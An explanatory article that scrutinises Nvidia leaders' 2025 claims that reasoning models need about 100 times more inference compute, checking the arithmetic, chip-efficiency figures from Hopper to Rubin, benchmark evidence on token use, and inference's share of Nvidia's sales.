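# Nvidia leaders' claims that reasoning models multiply demand for inference compute

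## What Nvidia's leaders said about reasoning and computing demand

Nvidia's chips run most of the world's AI. In early 2025 its leaders began telling investors and customers that reasoning models, a new kind of AI program, need about 100 times as much computing as earlier programs. The best-known version of this claim comes from Jensen Huang, then chief executive, in his keynote on 18 March 2025 at GTC, Nvidia's yearly conference in San Jose. According to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, he said the amount of computing AI now needed was "easily 100 times more than we thought we needed this time last year".

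Nvidia sells hardware for this computing, so its leaders' forecasts of greater demand are also forecasts of its own sales. Data-center products brought in $35.6 billion of the company's $39.3 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s sales leap 78% as it starts producing more next-generation Blackwell GPUs* (2025). Colette Kress, the finance chief, joined Huang in telling investors that reasoning models multiply demand for inference computing. On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned that day and that Kress had become interim chief executive while remaining finance chief.

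### Tokens, training and inference

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Huang's example in the keynote was "the", which can stand alone or begin "them", "theory" or "theatrics". To write, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the process with the longer text. Each prediction takes a great many arithmetic operations, which engineers also call FLOPs. Writing twice as much therefore takes about twice the arithmetic, or somewhat more because the later predictions use a longer text.

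AI companies use computing power to train models and to run them. Training starts with pretraining on a very large body of data. Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems repeatedly and a scoring program rewards the good attempts. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

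The "100 times" statements are mainly about inference, but in the keynote Huang also counted the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. He described hundreds of topics, millions of examples and hundreds of tries at each, with every try using tens of thousands of tokens. That adds up to trillions of tokens before any customer uses the model. Nvidia has a separate multiple for training. In *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, an explainer on the company's blog, Briski estimates that adapting one published model into all its specialized descendants could take around 30 times the computing of the original pretraining.

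### How a reasoning model differs

Nvidia uses "one-shot" to describe the older style of reply, in which the model starts answering immediately, without intermediate steps. Briski compares this to a person answering "two plus two" without thinking. If asked for a business plan to raise profits by 10%, the same person would first work through several options.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It generates the first step as ordinary tokens, which become part of the input for the next step, and continues this way until it produces an answer. Developers call this text a chain of thought, and users may see only part of it. As Huang pointed out, the underlying technology has not changed. The model still predicts the next token, but it generates many more tokens.

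Other methods add tokens by having the model try the same problem several times. The system can then keep the most common answer or the one a scoring program rates highest. Ten attempts use about ten times as many tokens as one. The system can also explore a tree of possible steps and drop the poor branches. A model can also check its work, for instance by substituting its solution to a quadratic equation back into the equation.

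In a demonstration Nvidia prepared for the keynote, two models had to seat guests at a wedding table, subject to traditions, camera angles and family feuds. The older model answered in 439 tokens and got the seating wrong, while R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used almost 9,000 tokens and got it right.

### The statements, February to May 2025

The figure was in print before either executive used it on the occasions for which it became known. By mid-February 2025 Briski had written that reasoning "can easily require over 100x compute for challenging queries", compared with a single inference pass on a traditional model. This is a careful version. It covers hard queries only, and the example is complex custom code that might take the model minutes or even hours to write. (An engineer would normally take a "single inference pass" to mean the production of one token,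 which would make the comparison trivial. Briski evidently means one answer given at once.)

On 26 February 2025, Nvidia held its earnings call for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2025, which had ended in late January. A month before the call, R1 had set off a 17% one-day fall in Nvidia's shares, and investors wanted to know whether cheap, capable models would reduce demand for chips. Kress told them that reasoning AI "can require 100 times more compute per task" than one-shot inference. Huang made a stronger claim when an analyst asked whether customers would build separate installations for inference. According to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, he replied that the tokens generated and the inference computing needed are "already a hundred times more" than for the one-shot answers of early language models. He added that future models would use thousands of times more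 computing, and perhaps one day millions of times more. At the end of the call, he said in terms closer to Kress's that "a single query can demand 100 times more compute".

In its results announcement the same day, NVIDIA (2025) quoted Huang as saying that reasoning AI "adds another scaling law". A scaling law in this sense is an observed pattern in which a model improves fairly predictably as it is given more computing. Developers had relied on such patterns in training for years. Huang was claiming one for inference, which would give customers a reason to keep buying chips after they had finished training a model.

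Huang also told CNBC that day that the reasoning process takes "100 times more than what we used to do", according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia CEO Huang says AI has to do ‘100 times more' computation*. The quotation doesn't specify what "we used to do" refers to, but the headline writer took it to mean computation at the time of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

In the keynote on 18 March, Huang said "almost the entire world got it wrong" about the computing AI would require, then made the comparison to the previous year's expectation. A minute or two later he applied the figure of 100 to tokens, saying a reasoning model generates "easily 100 times more" of them. He said the total could come from generating 100 times the tokens, or from generating ten times the tokens ten times as fast. Investors were unconvinced that day, and Nvidia's shares fell 3.4%, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia CEO Huang says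 chipmaker well positioned for shift in AI*.

The next day Huang told CNBC's Jim Cramer that "this reasoning AI consumes 100 times more compute than a non-reasoning AI", as quoted in NBC Miami's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang on why DeepSeek's new model will need ‘100 times more computing'*. Huang left out Kress's "can" and Briski's restriction to challenging queries. Nvidia kept both qualifications in its technical marketing. On its page for Blackwell Ultra, a chip system it was then bringing to market, the company wrote that long thinking "can require 100x more compute than a single inference pass", and limited the claim to "incredibly complex tasks".

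On 28 May Huang gave a higher figure, saying in prepared remarks that reasoning takes hundreds to thousands of times more tokens per task than one-shot inference, according to the official transcript, NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Asked later in the call how much of the new demand Nvidia could serve, he put the tokens at "1,000 times more than a one-shot chatbot". He did not explain the tenfold increase since March, but he may have had a harder kind of task in mind. In the same answer he described a model that plans several paths, uses tools, and reads documents and web pages before it replies. By August SiliconANGLE (2025) was giving a range of 100 to 1,000 times the computing per task, "according to Nvidia and other sources". In March 2026 Huang spoke of a millionfold rise in demand for inference since 2023, as jazracherif (2026) noted in *GTC 2026 Keynote*.

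### One number, several quantities

Set side by side, the statements of early 2025 do not describe the same thing.

| What is 100 times larger | Compared with | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| All the computing that AI needs | What "we" expected a year earlier | Huang, 18 March |
| Tokens per answer | A one-shot answer | Huang, 26 February and 18 March |
| Computing per task or query | A one-shot answer | Kress and Huang, 26 February; Huang, 19 March |
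| Computing for very hard queries | A single pass of a traditional model | Briski, by mid-February; Blackwell Ultra page |

Converting one row to another requires extra assumptions. For example, computing rises at the same rate as the token count if every token takes the same amount of computing to produce, but Huang said this was not so in the wedding demonstration, where the reasoning model was also the more complex of the two. Computing rises faster than the token count if the reasoning model is larger, and more slowly if it is smaller.

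The step from a single task to all of AI is much bigger. Suppose, for illustration, that one query in ten goes to a reasoning model and takes 100 times the computing, while the other nine are unchanged. Total computing then rises about 11-fold. If the number of queries also grows tenfold, the total rises about 110-fold, with no further increase in computing per query. Each row of the table therefore needs its own evidence, because a 100-fold increase per task could be real while the total rises far less, and the total could rise more than 100-fold mostly because more people were using AI.

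The claim in the first row also lacks a baseline. Huang compared the need for computing with what was expected in March 2024, but gave no figure for that expectation in chips, operations or dollars. It is also unclear whose expectation he meant. "We" might mean Nvidia, but his remark that almost the entire world got it wrong suggests the whole industry. Rosenbush and Bousquette (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Says AI Computing Needs to Surge 100-Fold*, took it that way, writing that the world will need 100 times more computing power for advanced AI than it had thought necessary a year before. They also used the future tense, while Huang had spoken of the amount needed "at this point". Without a starting figure, no later count of chips or tokens can confirm or refute this version of the claim. The per-answer versions can be tested, because anyone can give two models the same question and count the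 tokens.

### Nvidia's argument

The argument behind all these statements does not depend on the exact multiple. "The longer it thinks, the better the answer," Huang told analysts in May. A model thinks by writing tokens, so longer thinking means more tokens.

Huang said in the keynote that if an answer takes too long, "the customer's not going to come back", just as with web search. A model that writes many more tokens must therefore write them faster. The speed per user, which is the number of tokens per second that one user receives, is what matters to the person waiting.

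A data center operator has to trade the speed of each user's reply against throughput, the tokens per second that the whole installation produces for everyone. Throughput matters because the operator earns its money from tokens; Huang calls such a data center an "AI factory". The economical way to run AI chips is batching, which means handling many users' requests together. This raises throughput but slows each reply. Tuning the software can improve the tradeoff, but no installation can maximize both speeds. Huang's remedy was more computing power, more memory, and more bandwidth, the rate at which the machine can move data.

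Nvidia sells that remedy in successive generations of data-center chips: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. The main Blackwell system joins 72 chips in one rack so they can work together on a large model. Huang said in May that Nvidia had designed the system so that a model could do all this thinking and the user could "still get a response as quickly as possible".

The link between longer thinking and better answers is the best-supported part of the argument, but it is stronger for hard questions than for easy ones. Briski concedes this, writing that quick replies suit simple questions well. The amount of extra hardware the argument calls for therefore depends on what share of people's questions are hard, which the figure of 100 doesn't indicate.

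Critics question Nvidia's claim on three points. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, calls the two factors of ten in the arithmetic "completely made up". The investors who sold Nvidia's shares after R1 worried that cheaper tokens would cancel the extra demand. The third point is whether sales and usage support the claim. Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia’s race to win the Super Bowl of AI*, asked whether customers would keep paying $30,000 to $40,000 a chip with the returns still unclear, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* describes skeptics who thought AI could never earn back the trillions that companies planned to spend on it.

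## Whether reasoning takes 100 times more computing per answer

In the March 2025 keynote, Huang attributed the 100-fold increase in computing either to 100 times as many tokens or to "10 times tokens, 10 times faster", according to Rev's transcript.

### Ten times ten

The arithmetic in the version based on tokens alone is correct if each token takes the same number of operations. This version appears in Nvidia-branded slides that _ksasaki presented in April 2025 (*GTC 2025 AI*). The slides list 100 tokens for a model that answers from what it learned in training and about 10,000 for one that reasons, hence "100X cost". At the slide's price of 50 cents per million tokens, the short answer costs 0.005 cents and the long one 0.5 cents.

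But the result depends on taking 100 tokens, perhaps 75 English words, as the length of an ordinary answer. If an ordinary answer is 500 tokens, the same 10,000 tokens are a 20-fold increase. The analyst firm TBR says in *Sheer Scale of GTC 2025 Reaffirms NVIDIA’s Position at the Epicenter* that older models use hundreds of tokens per answer and reasoning models use thousands or even tens of thousands. Depending on which ends of those ranges one compares, the multiple could be ten or well over 100.

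The version that multiplies tokens by speed has a worse problem, because speed is a rate and the product would not be a count of operations even if both factors were well measured. Lockwood restates this version as ten times more tokens per request and a tenth of the delay per token, which together leave the total wait unchanged. Lockwood says both tens are made up, which is a fair criticism because Huang cited no measurement for them.

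Suppose a one-shot answer has 500 tokens and arrives in ten seconds, which is 50 tokens a second. If a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens, it has to write 500 tokens a second to finish in the same time.

- Operations per answer = operations per token × tokens. This rises tenfold.
- Operations per second = operations per token × tokens ÷ seconds. This also rises tenfold, because the seconds haven't changed.

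Nothing here rises 100-fold. The model writes ten times faster because it has ten times as much to write in the same time, so multiplying the two tens counts one increase twice. (A driver who covers ten times the distance in an hour has gone ten times as far, however fast the car was going.)

Just before citing the two factors of ten, Huang said that the reasoning model might be "more complex". If it used ten times as many operations per token, generating ten times as many tokens would take 100 times the operations. But he didn't say how much more complex the model might be, and he attributed the second factor of ten to speed.

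### What speed costs

The best defense of Huang is that customers buy or rent machines rather than computing operations, and a machine that serves people quickly produces far fewer tokens in total.

Huang explained in the keynote that the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory to produce a token, then read them again for the next one. When an operator batches many users together, each read produces a token for every user in the batch. With only a few users, a read takes nearly as much memory work but produces only a few tokens, leaving much of the chips' capacity for arithmetic unused. Small batches do make each step faster, and the operator can speed it up further by spreading the model over more chips. TBR notes that giving one user more chips speeds up that user's reply but generally lowers the output of the whole installation.

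In the slides that NVIDIA (2025) prepared for the keynote, the batch size on the Blackwell curve ranges from 3,072 at the high-throughput end to two at the end where each user gets the fastest reply.

Huang said one megawatt of Hopper chips could produce about 2.5 million tokens a second if the operator batched heavily and customers were willing to wait a very long time, but about 100,000 if each user was to receive 100 tokens a second. Each token in the second case takes 25 times as much hardware time, although the model performs the same operations to produce it.

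In the earlier example, a megawatt produces 5,000 one-shot answers of 500 tokens each per second in the heavily batched setup, but only 20 reasoning answers of 5,000 tokens each per second in the fast setup. Each reasoning answer therefore needs 250 times as much hardware for only ten times as many tokens, so Huang's figure of 100 times looks low in this example.

Huang's figures show that serving users faster can multiply the hardware needed, by an amount that depends on how fast the operator was serving them before. But 250 is not a reliable estimate of the true multiple, because the example compares the slowest possible chatbot with a fast reasoning model. People were not waiting "a very long time" for ordinary chatbots in 2024, so the realistic starting point lies somewhere between Huang's two settings. He also gave no speed per user for the heavily batched setting, so nobody can work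 out from his two figures how much more hardware a tenfold gain in speed requires. The figures also come from Nvidia's simulations of its own machines.

Huang calculated on stage that, at $10 per million tokens, a megawatt of heavily batched computing would earn $25 million a second. Lockwood noticed the error. At that price, the 2.5 million tokens produced each second bring in $25, while the 100,000 produced at the fast setting bring in $1. To earn the same income at the fast setting, an operator would have to charge $250 per million tokens.

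The extra factor for speed applies only when a person is waiting for the answer. In the same keynote, Huang described giving an AI long research projects, including one for which it read 94 websites before writing a report. Someone who starts a job like that and does something else in the meantime can tolerate a slow reply, so the operator can batch the work.

Waiting time is also a poor measure of computing. The investment firm Deepwater's *We Should Believe Jensen’s Claim That Reasoning Increases Demand for Compute* (2025) backed Huang's figure by treating five minutes of thinking as 150 to 300 times the computing of a one-shot prompt, but the length of a wait depends on the chips, the batch size and any web pages the model has to fetch. In the slides that _ksasaki presented, Nvidia projected that an answer from R1 would take a minute and a half on a Hopper chip system, at 35 tokens a second,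 and ten seconds on Blackwell Ultra, at 350. Both systems would perform the same number of operations, because the model and the answer are the same.

### The wedding table

Huang's seating demonstration allows a more direct check. R1 used roughly 8,600 tokens, close to 20 times the older model's 439. Nvidia's slide also gave a figure for computing. IN2P3's *Keynote*, a set of notes on the talk, records "20x more token, 150x more computing" beside the two counts. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) repeated both multiples the next day to support the view that demand would grow faster than efficiency, but did not derive them.

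For tokens to rise 20-fold and computing 150-fold, each R1 token must take 7.5 times as much computing as a token from the older model. Huang gave no explanation on stage beyond R1's greater complexity, but a standard estimate makes it possible to test the figure:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The factor of 2 reflects that each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. The estimate leaves out the computing for attention to earlier text, which is fairly small for answers of this length.

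R1 is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only a few of its many groups of parameters for each token. About 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time, so its 8,600 tokens took around 640 trillion operations.

Huang described the other model only as a "last generation language model". A 70-billion-parameter Llama, one of Meta's freely downloadable models, is a reasonable stand-in, since NVIDIA used one as a comparison elsewhere in the keynote slides. Llama 3 models use all their parameters for every token, so the 70-billion version would have needed about 61 trillion operations for its 439 tokens. R1 used roughly ten times as many operations. This is half the increase in tokens, because R1, though much larger, does less arithmetic per token.

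The result is sensitive to the choice of Llama. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes, and they give very different answers:

| Older model | R1's operations, counting active parameters | Counting all 671 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | about 90 times | about 1,640 times |
| Llama, 70 billion | about 10 times | about 190 times |
| Llama, 405 billion | about 1.8 times | about 32 times |

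None of these figures is 150. If Nvidia counted only R1's active parameters, the older model would need about 5 billion parameters to produce that figure. If it counted all of R1's parameters, the older model would need about 88 billion, which is not far from 70 billion, so Nvidia may have counted them all. Huang's description of the demonstration also suggests this, since he spoke of the machine taking in the entire model, with trillions of parameters in future cases, to produce each token.

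Counting all 671 billion of R1's parameters would overstate the number of operations by a factor of about 18. The count is a better description of the hardware, because the machine must keep every parameter in memory whether or not a given token uses it. In a large batch, different users' tokens also use different experts, so the chips end up reading much of the model at each step. But a large batch spreads that reading over many users, so the whole-model count is a poor guide to the resources one answer uses in a busy data center.

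Huang called the older model's wrong answer "439 wasted tokens". Someone who needs a correct seating plan can't use a wrong one, however few tokens it took. That is a good argument for paying for the longer answer, and a ratio of computing per answer doesn't capture it. But it doesn't change how much computing the longer answer took.

### How many tokens reasoning models use in practice

One puzzle, chosen by a company that sells the hardware, is weak evidence about answers in general. Nvidia's own chip comparisons suggest a smaller gap. Its keynote slides end with the line "Reasoning 100X One-Shot", but the comparisons earlier in the slides use two sample workloads. The ordinary one has 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. The one Huang presented as typical of reasoning has 32,000 of input and 8,000 of output. Its output is four times as long, and its total number of tokens is about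 13 times as large. If the same model ran both, the reasoning workload would take roughly 13 times as many operations, or somewhat more because the model would have to refer back to a longer text.

Independent counts from around the same time fall in a similar range. *LLM responses to benchmark questions are getting longer over time* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that reasoning models used about eight times as many tokens on average as other models to answer standard test questions. Reasoning models' answers were growing about fivefold a year and other models' about twofold, so the gap was widening. Test questions are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so an average over everyday use could well be lower.

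Agents use more tokens because they go through many rounds of reading, planning and calling tools. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that, in its own data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many as a chat. Anthropic sells tokens, so it has an interest in the subject, but it published the numbers as a warning that only valuable tasks would justify the expense.

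These measurements are averages, and Briski's version of the claim was about "challenging queries". An agent that works on code for hours can easily write 100 times as many tokens as a one-shot answer contains. The measurements are evidence against 100 as a typical multiple, but they don't rule it out for hard tasks.

Some of the extra tokens also do not improve the answer. In the slides that _ksasaki presented, a reasoning model seating a family of eight lists all eight people correctly, says "Wait, that's 7", and then recounts them and gets eight. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that early reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional ones to reach the same answer to the sum in its title. The models often found the solution on their first attempt, then solved the problem again in other ways. The researchers then trained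 a model to prefer its shorter correct solutions, which cut its token use on mathematics problems with little loss of accuracy.

Commercial developers have the same incentive, because every unnecessary token uses machine time. OpenAI (2025) said in *Introducing GPT-5* that its new model outperformed its earlier reasoning model o3 while writing 50 to 80% fewer tokens. It also added a router to ChatGPT that sends easy questions to a fast model and keeps the long reasoning for hard ones. Cutting tokens by 50 to 80% would reduce a 20-fold increase to between four- and tenfold on the same question. But if developers use the saving to work on harder problems, the token count per answer may not fall at all.

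## Blackwell's efficiency figures and whether cheaper tokens reduce demand for chips

Nvidia tells customers that reasoning needs far more computing and that each new generation of its chips makes tokens far cheaper. The second claim weakens the first as a reason to buy more chips. If a customer needs 100 times as many tokens and each new chip produces 50 times as many as an old one, the customer needs only twice as many chips. If the customer needs only 10 times as many tokens, a fifth as many chips will do. Huang joked about this in the March 2025 keynote while comparing a 100-megawatt data center of Hopper chips with one of Blackwell chips. He imagined his sales staff objecting, "Jensen, you're selling them less", according to Rev's transcript.

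### The fall in Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek

Investors had acted on a similar worry two months earlier. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company in history, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). NBC DFW reported that Dell, Oracle and Super Micro, which rely on Nvidia's chips for their data-center business, each fell by at least 8.7%.

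Some of the selling was about competition, since R1 had shaken what Fortune (2025) called the "perceived dominance" of American AI companies. Investors also worried about demand for chips, because if developers could build and run capable models with much less computing, the industry might already have planned more data centers than it needed. Analysts at the brokerage Cantor described fears that spending on AI chips had peaked, according to Gizchina's *NVIDIA Loses $600 Billion as US Reacts to DeepSeek’s Rise*, but the analysts themselves expected demand for computing to rise and advised clients to buy Nvidia's shares.

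Nvidia responded that day by praising R1 as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", another name for the inference scaling law that Huang described to investors a month later. The reply was fair because R1 is cheap per token but generates many tokens.

### What the 25 and the 40 measured

In that keynote Huang said Blackwell had 25 times the performance of Hopper on an ordinary workload and 40 times on a reasoning workload. He compared the two at equal power, one megawatt each, because the electricity supply limits how much a data center can produce.

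The multiples came from a chart with throughput per megawatt on the vertical axis and speed per user on the horizontal. Huang said the goal was to maximize "the area under the curve, the product of X and Y". He marked the point on each curve where an operator would probably run the machines, and compared the squares beneath those points.

Lockwood objects that this multiplies throughput by speed, which gives a "goofy metric" in tokens per second squared. A system five times better on both would score 25, but its operator would have only five times as many tokens to sell. The tokens would also arrive five times as fast, and customers might pay more for that. At equal speed per user, Lockwood puts Hopper at about 2 million tokens a second per megawatt and Blackwell at 9.2 million, a gain of 4.6 times. The square of 4.6 is about 21, so his explanation accounts for most of the 25.

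Huang himself gave a similar number in his March 2026 keynote. In his example, an operator divides a data center's power equally among four grades of service, from free to premium, and earns five times as much with Blackwell as with Hopper, according to the transcript from NVIDIA (2026).

Huang also gave much larger multiples in 2025, 68 for Blackwell and 900 for a later Rubin system. These compare how much arithmetic the chips in one tightly linked group can do together. Blackwell's group has 72 chips and Hopper's has eight, so group size alone accounts for a factor of nine. Patel and colleagues reported the matching cost cuts as 87% for Blackwell and 99.97% for Rubin. An 87% cut makes Blackwell's tokens about eight times cheaper, far less than 68. The Rubin figure looks like an error, because even a 900-fold gain at no extra cost would cut the cost per token by only 99.89%.

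### SemiAnalysis's tests

Better evidence came in February 2026 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) tested nearly 1,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD. They compared throughput at the same speed per user, so their results don't have the flaw Lockwood found. Nvidia lent hardware and its engineers helped tune its systems, but AMD's engineers also helped tune theirs, and anyone can inspect the test code.

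The gain depended heavily on how fast each user received tokens. Running R1 at 75 tokens a second per user, a Blackwell system produced up to 55 times as many tokens per chip as Hopper. At 116 tokens a second, Blackwell Ultra produced up to 100 times as many. Some of that came from storing the model's numbers in four bits on Blackwell and eight on Hopper, but with eight bits on both, the gain still reached 65 times.

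After allowing for Blackwell's higher cost, Patel and colleagues found that it produced 65 times as many tokens per dollar at 116 tokens a second, and 9.7 times as many at 40. The slower speed is closer to how people were using R1, since the typical company selling access to it served each user about 35 tokens a second. At around that speed, Blackwell made tokens about ten times cheaper, a very large gain for one generation of chips but far below the headline figure.

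Blackwell's advantage over Hopper grows with the speed of service because Hopper performs poorly at high speeds, while Blackwell's larger group of linked chips helps it perform much better. In 2024, when Huang promised up to 30 times Hopper's performance, SemiAnalysis criticized Nvidia for exploiting this difference by comparing Hopper's worst case with a reasonable case for Blackwell. In 2026, the firm concluded that Huang had understated the improvement.

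"Nobody believed me", Huang told the 2026 keynote audience, recalling that he had claimed a 35-fold gain per watt the year before. He said Patel had accused him of "sandbagging" because the true figure was 50. Huang's figures in the 2025 keynote were actually 25 and 40. The tests support the size of the gain he claimed for fast service, but they don't support his 2025 arithmetic or show a gain of 35 or 50 for a chatbot running at ordinary speed.

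Nvidia itself puts the result at "up to" 50 times the throughput per megawatt and 35 times lower cost per token. Eassa writes on the company's blog, in *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*, that the biggest saving comes at low latency, when each user gets a fast reply. Nvidia's product page restricts both figures to "low-latency agentic workloads". The gain also depends on the model. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, from August 2026, puts Blackwell Ultra's gain over Hopper at up to 15 times per megawatt when both run DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro on recorded coding sessions.

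### The cost of a token

In a post on the economics of inference, NVIDIA (2026) gives the formula behind the 35-fold saving:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of a chip ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1 million

In Nvidia's example, a Hopper chip running R1 costs $1.41 an hour and produces 90 tokens a second, or 324,000 an hour, so a million tokens cost $4.35. Nvidia gives the cost as $4.20, presumably because 90 is a rounded figure. A Blackwell Ultra chip costs $2.65 an hour and produces 6,000 tokens a second, or 21.6 million an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.12.

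The same example shows why Nvidia quotes several multiples for one pair of machines. Each Blackwell Ultra chip produces about 65 times as many tokens as a Hopper chip. But it also draws more power and costs nearly twice as much per hour, so the gain is about 50 times per megawatt and about 35 times per dollar. Nvidia doesn't give the speed per user in this example. It was probably between 40 and 116 tokens a second, because 35 lies between SemiAnalysis's figures for those speeds, 9.7 and 65.

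The hourly cost also depends on what Nvidia charges. Lockwood noted that if a Blackwell system really earned 40 times as much as a Hopper one, Nvidia could justify charging up to 40 times more per chip. Customers keep most of the saving in Nvidia's example, but they would keep none of it at that maximum price.

### Rubin

For Rubin, Nvidia promised up to ten times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt, and tokens at a tenth of the cost. Tests published by the cloud company CoreWeave in July 2026, run on a pre-production machine and again with R1, appeared to confirm this. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) shows that the tenfold gain in CoreWeave's comparison appears at about 150 tokens a second per user, and only against a Blackwell system running software from 2025.

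Rubin's advantage per megawatt over Blackwell Ultra with July 2026 software was about two times at speeds up to 100 tokens a second and about four times at 200. It reached 5.4 times at 300, but Ibarra and colleagues point out that Blackwell Ultra could barely run at that speed, which inflates the ratio. Rubin also costs more to own, at $3.57 per chip-hour by their estimate, compared with $2.36 for Blackwell Ultra. SemiAnalysis had not verified CoreWeave's measurements and expected Rubin to improve as engineers tuned its software.

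A month later Nvidia announced much larger gains for Rubin, with up to 30 times Blackwell Ultra's throughput per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost per token. Nvidia measured these gains itself on the recorded coding sessions with V4 Pro, and SemiAnalysis had yet to review them. Long sessions like these should suit Rubin, which has faster memory than Blackwell, so the gain may well be larger than on R1. But the 30-fold figure is a maximum reported by the seller, and CoreWeave's tenfold figure shrank by more than half at most speeds when Ibarra and colleagues used a current baseline.

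### Whether cheaper tokens mean fewer chips

The day after the 2025 keynote, Patel and colleagues wrote that "the market" feared better software and chips would save so much computing that demand for hardware would fall, leaving a "token glut". They did not name any analyst who had forecast such a glut.

Patel and colleagues thought cheaper tokens would increase demand for chips, and cited Jevons' paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power was worth using in more places. Patel and colleagues argued that the cost of inference was likewise holding back uses of AI that people already wanted, which cheaper tokens would make affordable. They compared anyone worried about falling token prices to someone who, during the fiber-optic bubble, watched the cost of sending data fall and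 overlooked the websites that would use the cheap capacity.

The comparison is less reassuring than intended, because many of the companies that paid for the cable went bankrupt before the websites came. Patel and colleagues answer that demand for bandwidth has limits while demand for intelligence "grows to infinity", but this is only an assertion, and it suits the interests of anyone selling chips.

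Cheaper tokens could increase total spending on inference, an effect known as Jevons' paradox, but only if token use grows by a larger factor than the cost per token falls. If that cost fell 35-fold, token use would have to grow more than 35-fold for spending to rise.

By Huang's figures, a reasoning answer uses 100 times as many tokens as a one-shot answer, and each token costs one thirty-fifth as much on Blackwell Ultra as on Hopper. A reasoning answer on Blackwell Ultra therefore costs about three times as much as a one-shot answer did on Hopper. It takes about twice as much electricity and one and a half times as many chips. But 100 is at the high end. By August 2026 Nvidia was itself citing data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, that put agents' token use at 15 times that of a simple chat request. The table shows the cost of one answer, as a multiple of the one-shot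 answer on Hopper, if it uses 15 times as many tokens, 100 times as many, or 8 times as many, which is the average Epoch AI measured.

| Tokens per answer | If tokens are 10 times cheaper (ordinary speed) | If tokens are 35 times cheaper (Nvidia's figure) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times as many (Epoch AI) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 15 times as many (OpenRouter) | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 times as many (Huang) | 10 | 2.9 |

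Nvidia's best figures for its chips weaken its argument about demand. If tokens are 35 times cheaper and an agent uses 15 times as many, people would have to make more than twice as many requests for spending on inference to return to its earlier level. They may easily do so, but the growth would then come from more use as well as from longer thinking.

Operators can also use the efficiency gain to serve each user faster. In one set of tests in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200, so a tenfold gain in speed cancelled out a 30-fold gain in efficiency. Some customers will pay for the extra speed. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic sells a fast mode of one of its models at about 2.5 times the normal speed for six to twelve times the price.

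Huang's calculation of what an "AI factory" earns does not account for demand. The corrected sum, $25 a second at $10 per million tokens, gives $790 million a year from one megawatt of Hopper chips. Lockwood reworked it at equal speed and got over $500 million a year per megawatt for Hopper and well over $2.5 billion for Blackwell. A 100-megawatt Blackwell site would then earn more than $275 billion a year, nearly twice the annualized sales of Nvidia's whole data-center business at the time.

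The result is absurd because the calculation keeps the price at $10 however many tokens come onto the market. NVIDIA used similar reasoning in October 2025, when it said a $5 million Blackwell system could generate $75 million in token revenue. By early 2026, two of the providers that Patel and colleagues examined were charging $5.40 and $6 per million tokens of R1's output. The Jevons argument depends on lower prices bringing in new uses, but lower prices also mean that an operator can't count on selling 35 times as many tokens for 35 times the revenue.

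The worry about a chip glut is strongest where savings come from software, because those savings require no new chips. Patel and colleagues found that one technique, which lets R1 draft several tokens at once and check them together, cut the cost on the same Blackwell hardware from about 25 cents per million tokens to under 6. An operator with a fixed amount of work could use it and leave three-quarters of its machines idle. By May 2026, though, SemiAnalysis was describing a "flood of demand" from agents alongside a sharp fall in the cost of tokens.

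## Inference's share of Nvidia's sales and the growth in demand since 2025

If reasoning has multiplied the demand for inference, inference should make up a growing share of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia doesn't report inference revenue separately, so its accounts don't show whether this has happened. Its executives estimated the share on three earnings calls in 2024, all before OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model that September.

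### The 40% estimate

Kress told investors on 21 February 2024 that "approximately 40%" of data-center revenue over the past year had been for AI inference, according to Rev's *Nvidia Q4 2023 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2024). Data-center revenue for that fiscal year was $47.5 billion, so inference would have brought in about $19 billion. Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore said the number was bigger than he had expected. He asked what the share had been a year earlier and how Nvidia measured it, since customers sometimes use the same chips for training and inference.

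Huang answered neither question. He said the estimate was "probably understated" and then talked about recommender systems, the programs that choose which news, videos and products people see online. Companies used to run these on ordinary processors and had recently begun moving them to Nvidia's chips. He seems to have meant that the estimate missed some of this work, though he didn't say so.

His answer shows that Nvidia's 40% included work such as ranking videos, which is inference but doesn't involve reasoning or writing thousands of tokens. The share of such work is unknown, and demand for it could grow without reasoning models.

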